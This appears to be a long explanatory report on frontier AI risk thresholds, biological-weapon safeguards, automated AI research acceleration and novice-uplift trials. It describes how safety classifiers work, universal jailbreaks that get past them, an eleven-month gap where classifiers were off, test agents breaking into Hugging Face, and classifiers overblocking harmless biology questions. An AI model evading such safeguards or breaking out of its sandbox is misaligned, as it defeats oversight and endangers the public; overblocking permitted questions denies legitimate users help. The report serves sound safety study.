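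A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. This is close to OpenAI's High level. CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic thinks there may be hundreds. Anthropic compares against a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023, so its baseline includes early chatbots, unlike OpenAI's.

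The CB-2 threshold used to be easier to meet. It covered AI that could "significantly help" such attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but now the AI must "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give these attackers significant uplift but concluded that they didn't meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one.

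There is a fair case for the new wording, because evaluators can try to determine whether a team could do without the specialist, while "significantly help" is vague enough to describe a good textbook. But Anthropic raised the threshold when its models may already have passed the old one, and it kept the vaguer phrase for CB-1. Anyone comparing Anthropic's findings on novel weapons from different years has to check which definition it was using.

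The Risk Report also estimates how much danger remains after safeguards, which is a separate question from whether a model has reached a threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post explaining the report to security specialists, notes that none of the four risks was rated above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because models had begun to score so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure further gains.

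Anthropic's thresholds also bind it less than they used to. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

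Meta and xAI have shorter lists. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from early 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI credits it as one influence on its own five criteria. The Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control. It relies more directly on test scores. For example, it requires that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions.

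### Why automated research is on the lists

Companies track automated AI research because it could lead to other dangers, though it harms nobody directly. Anthropic warns that rapid progress in AI could make all the other dangers on its list develop very quickly. In its view, the time between a model that helps novices a little and one that replaces a specialist might shrink from years to months. OpenAI adds that new abilities could appear faster than its staff can find and deal with the risks, including the risk of losing control of the system.

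When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, it added safeguards that restricted requests in biology, cybersecurity and the development of frontier models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic also has ordinary business reasons for not wanting competitors to build models with its help.

The two companies set the threshold in very different places. At OpenAI, self-improvement becomes Critical if a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks instead of about twenty. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed and automation is plausibly responsible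 for a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic defines doubling with an example. If the computing used for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined effect is like having nine times as much computing. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, which a company moving at double speed gets in one year. The baseline is the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher.

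Doubling the speed of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because extra experiments may have to wait for chips or may produce fewer useful ideas. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but noted that others at METR disagreed. By the autumn, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but progress had not sped up by nearly that much.

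### METR's estimate and the dispute over the threshold

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to the report, as quoted by The Indian Express, scores on this version had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

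METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That would still satisfy the automation part of Anthropic's definition, which only requires automation to account for a substantial part of a doubling.

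METR itself described weaknesses in the estimate. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not for messier work. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

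Anthropic wrote in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

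Four days after METR's report, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. It estimated that progress was running at 1.88 times the old rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, however, it said in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that the company as a whole had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models".

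Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi thinks that an interval including 2 cannot support a finding that the model is below 2, and that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra also thought, from reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed it.

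Anthropic's definition applies when the company observes "or expects" a doubling, so its November 10 statement establishes that the threshold has been met. The remaining dispute is over when that happened and whether Anthropic was slow to admit it. Anthropic could honestly say "probably not yet" based on a best estimate of 1.88, but that estimate is a poor reason to treat the model as below the threshold if the threshold is meant to give early warning. OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious in such cases.

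Reaching this threshold also has smaller practical consequences than the argument might suggest. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and outside review of its Risk Reports. It doesn't include a halt to development, which OpenAI's framework requires at its Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

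### A ranking with invented numbers

OpenAI's framework sorts dangers into those it tracks and those it doesn't, but it contains no calculation that ranks biological dangers against cybersecurity dangers. Such a calculation would have to count only the harm a model adds. The figures in the following example are invented.

| | Pandemic attack | Lethal cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without the model | 0.1% | 10% |
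| Yearly chance with the model | 0.5% | 40% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Added expected deaths per year | 4,000 | 30 |
| Average wait with the model | 200 years | 2.5 years |

The model adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic attack that would kill a million people, which is 4,000 expected deaths a year. It also adds 30 points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that would kill 100 people, which is 30 expected deaths a year. Measured by expected deaths, the pandemic is more than 130 times as important. But if the yearly chances stay the same and the two events are independent, the cyberattack happens first about 99 times in 100. Over ten years, a cyberattack is almost certain, while a pandemic attack has about a 5 percent chance.

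A company that used these numbers could reasonably put most of its effort into biology and then spend a decade dealing with cyberattacks. Ten years without a pandemic attack would be the most likely result even if every number was right, but critics might conclude from it that the company had worried about the wrong thing. A cyberattack that killed 100 people might not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

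The ranking also depends on a very small increase in the yearly chance of a pandemic. The pandemic would rank level with the cyberattack if the model raised that chance from 0.1 percent to 0.103 percent, an increase of 0.003 percentage points instead of the estimated 0.4. Biology therefore stays on top even if the estimate is a hundred times too high. But researchers couldn't use trials or historical records to distinguish 0.103 percent from 0.1 percent, so they couldn't use data to refute someone who thinks the model adds practically nothing either.

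### The objection that companies rank what they can measure

OpenAI tracks only dangers it can measure, so its list may reflect the available tests as much as the dangers themselves. Nuclear weapons are more destructive than most cyberattacks, but OpenAI tracks cyberattacks and only researches nuclear weapons, largely because it can't study them properly. Similarly, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess".

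The companies reply that a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI puts dangers that need better threat models and tests in its Research Categories, and can move them to the tracked list later. Anthropic adds that AI research should come first anyway, because faster progress there would make the dangers in other fields arrive sooner.

The weakness of this reply is that it takes time. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that its threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication were not yet mature enough for full tracking. Fifteen months later, its test agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards against misalignment for some internal uses, but the company tightened its controls considerably after the break-in. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in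 which a model can use tools.

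## Biological weapons made by novices and the safeguards of 2025

In 2023 Amodei described to the Senate the danger that a person without specialist training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Because of this danger, Anthropic and then OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a new model in 2025, though neither had established that its model could give that much help.

### Where a model can help

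An attempt has six stages: intent, planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work, production and release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the process as requiring a lot of knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often held up at one or more bottlenecks.

A model contributes least to the attacker's intent. The attacker has to want to kill many people and keep trying after repeated failures. thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that very few people want to do this even in theory, so an attack probably won't happen until well after models have made one possible for some of those who would carry it out.

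Anthropic found that models helped novices most clearly at the planning stage, where the task is to write a document and a novice can ask as many follow-up questions as they like. A model is less useful for obtaining materials, since it can't supply them and sellers of synthetic DNA may screen orders.

People disagree most about laboratory work. The experts Anthropic consulted generally agreed that "tacit knowledge" (skill that people learn at the bench and rarely write down) matters, but some thought others overstate it as a barrier. Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory and paid for longer studies to find out. Researchers have since run a randomized trial with novices in a real laboratory.

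Producing and releasing a biological weapon also require physical work, and developers mainly use written questions to test how much a model can help with those stages. A correct answer about a late stage helps only an attacker who reaches that stage.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that a model would contribute mostly through long processes in which the attacker keeps returning with questions. The company doesn't publish which threat models it has prioritized, because it fears the details would encourage attempts. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its tests cover the bottlenecks that matter most.

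### Anthropic's evidence in May 2025

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* (Nolan, 2025) describes these levels as loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels. Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 applied to models that reached a threshold much like today's CB-1, which concerns help to novices.

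The company tested novice uplift most directly in a planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Average scores were 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent for the group with Claude Opus 4, each plus or minus 11 to 13 points.

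Opus 4 raised the average score about two and a half times. According to Anthropic's analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was under the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with groups this small, because if the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced an uplift of almost 2.9 times.

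The trial could never have reached the upper mark, an uplift of 5. The control group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone with Opus 4 would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two groups' scores. The trial could therefore produce a ratio low enough to reassure Anthropic, but not one high enough to show significant additional risk by the company's own standard.

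Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. Any one of these could end an attempt, so a score of 63 percent does not mean that a plan would work 63 percent of the time. Anthropic called written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence.

The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
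|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times significant | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the experts |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |

The long virology tasks are the most worrying of these because Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one of them. In these tasks, the model worked with software tools and had to design a workflow and laboratory protocols from start to finish. However, both scores allow for five attempts, and a novice with five different answers may not know which one is right. Anthropic made the same point about another of its biology tests.

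The questions with images come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organization SecureBio wrote. In the version Anthropic used, a model has to select every correct statement and no false ones. Experts average 22.1 percent. Anthropic had set that score as its threshold, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that it had released under ASL-2, already exceeded it. The company concluded that models now score too well for the test to be informative. A high score is some evidence that a model could advise a novice, but it isn't evidence that the novice could carry out the advice.

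Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models as an attacker might. They found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the pathway, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

### What "we cannot rule it out" means

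Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its reasoning depends on the difference between "rule-out" and "rule-in" tests. Most of its tests were rule-out tests, on which a poor score is good evidence that a model falls below a threshold, but a good score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. Proving that requires a rule-in test, which usually means a trial with human participants and takes far more work.

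When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that its policy at the time required stronger protections both for a model that had reached the threshold and for one that the company had not yet determined to be far enough below it. For Opus 4, that meant adding safeguards against misuse and protecting the model's parameters from theft. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the parameters take up so much space, these limits slow down any copying and give the company time to notice it. Anthropic also had to rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, and it promised to keep testing. It could still release the model, and it could remove the new protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

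"We cannot rule it out" therefore describes what Anthropic knew about Opus 4. It doesn't give the probability that the model could take a novice through all six stages, which may have been low.

The argument for acting anyway is that unnecessary safeguards would waste some computing power and annoy some biologists, whereas many people could die if a model needed safeguards and lacked them. The company also can't recall advice that an attacker has already received. Anthropic had practical reasons too. Tests take longer as a model approaches a threshold, and the company expected its first attempt at the protections to have faults, which it wanted to find before it depended on them.

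A weakness of the policy is that ruling out danger gets harder even if the danger doesn't grow. Once models saturate a rule-out test, a company can no longer use it to show that its next model is safe. The company might then keep its safeguards indefinitely without learning whether any novice could use the model to make a weapon. Precaution made sense in May 2025, but laboratory trials were still necessary.

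### OpenAI's warning and the decision on ChatGPT agent

In June 2025, OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected the company's coming models to reach the High level in biology. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors" of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, the worry was "novice uplift", meaning help for novices in reproducing threats that experts already know well. Heidecke said the world had not yet reached the point of completely new biological threats.

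A month later, in July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said this was a precaution, as it did not have definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the ability its High level describes. Treating a model as High is a weaker claim than saying it has reached High, so the decision doesn't confirm OpenAI's June prediction that a model would reach that level.

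Anthropic and OpenAI made much the same decision within about two months of each other. Their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than it might seem, because each company acted because it could not rule out the danger, and neither had watched a novice attempt the laboratory stages with its model's help.

### How the classifiers work

The main new safeguard on Opus 4 was a set of safety classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly permitted, and those that might be legitimate but also bear on the danger. It then used the constitution to generate artificial questions and answers, and trained language models on them to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The classifiers check what the user writes and what the model produces, and can stop an answer while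 the model is still writing it.

The safeguards mainly target the "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past both the model's training and the classifiers. They don't try to keep every dangerous fact from users. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it expects an attacker to need answers over a long period, which makes a trick that works only once less useful than one that keeps working.

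The commentator thezvi agrees that repeated help is more dangerous, but thinks a single exchange could still matter a great deal. An attacker might have mastered every step but one, and a single good answer could solve the last. This is a fair objection, since Anthropic also describes the pathway in terms of bottlenecks. Its importance depends on how many people are stuck at only one step, and nobody has published an estimate.

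When Anthropic repeated its simple test questions with the classifiers on, the classifiers blocked every harmful biology answer that Opus 4 had given without them. Determined attackers are harder to stop. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, and this and other testing found a small number that might have worked, which Anthropic said it had fixed. It aimed to respond to new ones within days or weeks, partly by having a model generate many variations of a known attack and training a classifier on them. Thezvi read the August 2026 Risk Report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

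Heidecke set an even higher standard for OpenAI. He told Axios that the company needed "near perfection" in detection, and that neither a 99 percent detection rate nor one failure in 100,000 would be enough. It also needed human reviewers to catch whatever the automated systems missed before it caused harm.

### What the classifiers cost

Classifiers are language models too, so they need extra computing for every exchange they read, whether or not it is an attack. In May 2025 Anthropic expected only a "moderate" increase. Amodei has since put the cost at nearly 5 percent of inference costs, the costs of running a model to answer its users. If inference cost $1 billion, that would be close to $50 million.

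Classifiers can also block far more legitimate users than attackers, because almost everyone who asks about biology is harmless. If, for example, a million people ask a biology question in a day and ten of them mean harm, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless questions will turn away about 10,000 legitimate users and catch at most ten attackers. A more lenient classifier would block fewer legitimate users but miss more attackers, unless it also got better at telling the two groups apart.

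Researchers and attackers may ask a model identical questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. When the questions are identical, a classifier can't distinguish the two groups from the text alone and would need information about who is asking.

Access programs are meant to supply that information. In 2025 Anthropic began to exempt organizations from some classifier blocks if it already had a relationship with them and had checked their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. It continued to monitor them and could switch the classifiers back on. By late 2026 it had a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gave professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. These programs shift some of the screening from the classifier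 to the people who check applications. An established laboratory can probably pass such checks more easily than a student or a small start-up.

### How Fable 5 blocked most of biology

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It rerouted blocked questions to a less capable model, which it calls a "fallback". In the launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the biology classifier, which would have delayed people who wanted the model for other work.

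Many users ran into the blocks. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards, some sessions stopped mid-task, and the overblocking became a running joke. One person complained that Fable 5 would not explain how babies are made.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with the help of outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. The change mostly helped patients, students and clinicians asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

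Fable 5.2 reduced the blocks again in November. Early testing showed about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 55 percent fewer blocks of all kinds, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology about as often as Fable 5 did after the August update, the two reductions together would leave roughly 9 biology blocks for every 100 at launch. Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research.

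Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The drop in blocks doesn't prove this, because either a more accurate classifier or a more lenient one would cause it. Measuring robustness would require attempts to break the safeguards. But if Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks did little for safety and stopped harmless users while the company worked out what to block.

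Anthropic also gave a stronger reason for its biology safeguards in August 2026 than it had in 2025. With Opus 4, it could not rule out significant help to novices. In 2026, it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", with capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. However, much of the argument now concerned sophisticated attackers, including state weapons programs, so it doesn't settle how far a novice could get with the model's help.

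### Eleven months without classifiers

For most of the first year, a large group of contractors could use Anthropic's models without these classifiers. Anthropic pays them to converse with its models and rate the answers, which it uses to improve the models. The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the biological classifiers had not run on any of this traffic, as The Next Web reported. This lasted from May 2025, the month Anthropic first released a model with the new protections, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

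The cause was a software setting Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning about exchanges the classifiers would normally have flagged. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the kind of attacker CB-1 describes. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer, who provokes harmful answers so that the company can fix them.

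Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. People checked the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondary account of the Risk Report.

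This is reassuring, but it would be more so if the main suspect were an ordinary contractor. An attacker who had taken a job as a red-teamer would have left conversations that looked like red-teaming, so a check of the 62 other conversations could miss that person. The search also depended on a model recognizing harmful requests that someone might have disguised as ordinary research, and the classifiers have the same problem.

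Anthropic assessed the biological risk as still low, though not negligible. It also retroactively raised the rating in its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, from "very low" to "low". That report had not covered contractor traffic, so the company had rated its safeguards without considering one of the largest gaps in them.

As thezvi reads the report, the company is mainly concerned with what the mistake implies about others like it, and he shares that concern. If someone told him they had gotten past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover and hadn't needed a jailbreak.

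## The laboratory trial of novices helped by language models

When Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards in 2025, neither company knew how far a novice would get at the laboratory bench with a model's help. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of that year, at about the time when the period in Amodei's forecast began. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind. (LLM stands for "large language model", the type of AI behind chatbots.)

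### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants then worked in 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025.

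The group with models could use any of those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available on August 7, with about two weeks left in the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifier blocks can't explain the result.

Participants had five tasks that together modeled the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. They gave each participant a goal and an inventory that mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones, but no instructions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

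Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

| Task | Completed with models (of 77) | Completed with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
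| Measuring small volumes | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

(The counts for single tasks follow from the differences and ratios in the paper.)

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with models finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant, with 80 percent of those with models succeeding compared with 63 percent of those without. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers tested several outcomes in two sets of participants and did not correct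 for the number of tests.

Even the nine people who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could make a weapon. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a workplace. They also did the tasks separately, whereas a real attempt would require combining them. In other ways the participants had a harder time than an attacker would, because they couldn't ask a person for help, study at home or continue after the eighth week.

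### How little nine completions can show

The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

If one more participant with models had succeeded and one fewer without, the direction of the result would have reversed, with five successes with models, four without, and a ratio of 1.23. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so it is bound to be small, and one or two lucky participants can change the result.

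With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 to pass the significance test that Hong and colleagues used, a success rate more than two and a half times as high. If models had doubled the rate, about ten people would have succeeded, and the difference would still not have been significant.

The researchers had expected far more completions. Their plan assumed that 19 percent would succeed without models and 40 percent with them. In a companion survey, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, expected 12 and 27 percent. The trial was large enough to detect differences of that size, but at the internet group's actual success rate, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

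To get more out of the data, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model after the trial. It combines the results of all five tasks and allows for some tasks being harder and some people more skilled. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to be the same as the one for the main measure.)

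Suppose 20 percent of novices can do a certain task with the internet alone. By the central estimate, about 28 percent could do it with a language model. At the low end of the interval only 15 percent could, which would mean the model made them less likely to succeed, and at the high end 52 percent could. The analysis puts the chance of any benefit at 85.5 percent. The models probably helped, and most of the interval lies above 1, but a one-in-seven chance that they didn't help is too high to call uplift established.

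The trial is more informative about very large effects. A fivefold uplift would have meant about 25 completions with models, but there were only four. The upper limit of 2.62 is slightly below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial, although that trial scored only written plans.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead on 21 of 22 steps, but the steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A further analysis put the probability that people with models tended to get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress, which could matter to an attacker with more than eight weeks.

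### Wrong advice and unpracticed hands

A common explanation for the result was that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily put into words. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what a procedure should look like. Participants with models also lost confidence in them between weeks two and eight, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

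The task of growing cells fits this explanation less well. It requires clean technique and judging whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half the internet group succeeded without one, which surprised the researchers. The group with models did badly at a different task, assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the right materials beforehand.

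Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that task in detail in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND compared the participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models had asked for materials and 56 had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the physical work.

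But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but an unsuitable method. The other 29 had plans that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore up to 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that the original coding implied.

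Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable plan. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, had described a similar problem, saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

If most novices failed because they were following a bad plan, a model that gives them a good one removes that obstacle. More accurate advice would have made little difference if nearly everyone had failed for lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. The older models also did poorly on badly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask.

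The reanalysis doesn't show that the 31 people would have succeeded with good advice. Some would probably have failed at the lab work anyway. The 29 with a workable plan may also have been more careful, in which case their 41 percent success rate is too high to expect from the others. The reanalysis also doesn't show that hands-on skill is unimportant, because more than half of those with a workable plan still failed. These counts come from a single task, and people may fail at other tasks, such as growing cells or producing a virus, for different reasons.

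### Novices answering questions at a computer

The same generation of models gave novices a large advantage in work done on a computer ("in silico"). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants without models could search the web but had to avoid its AI features.

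Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks without, so that each person's results with models could be compared with their own results without them. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks. They usually did one task each, either with models or without, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

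Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The abstract calls this 4.16 times "more accurate", which slightly overstates the gain because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large gain, and the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

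Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with experts on four of the test sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had also used, novices with models scored 28 percent and experts 22 percent, Hindustan Times reports. Recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, so the novices were getting much less out of the models than the models could provide. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

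The study has weaknesses. Only ten novices answered the written questions, which is a small sample no matter how many questions each answered. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which most beginners lack. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

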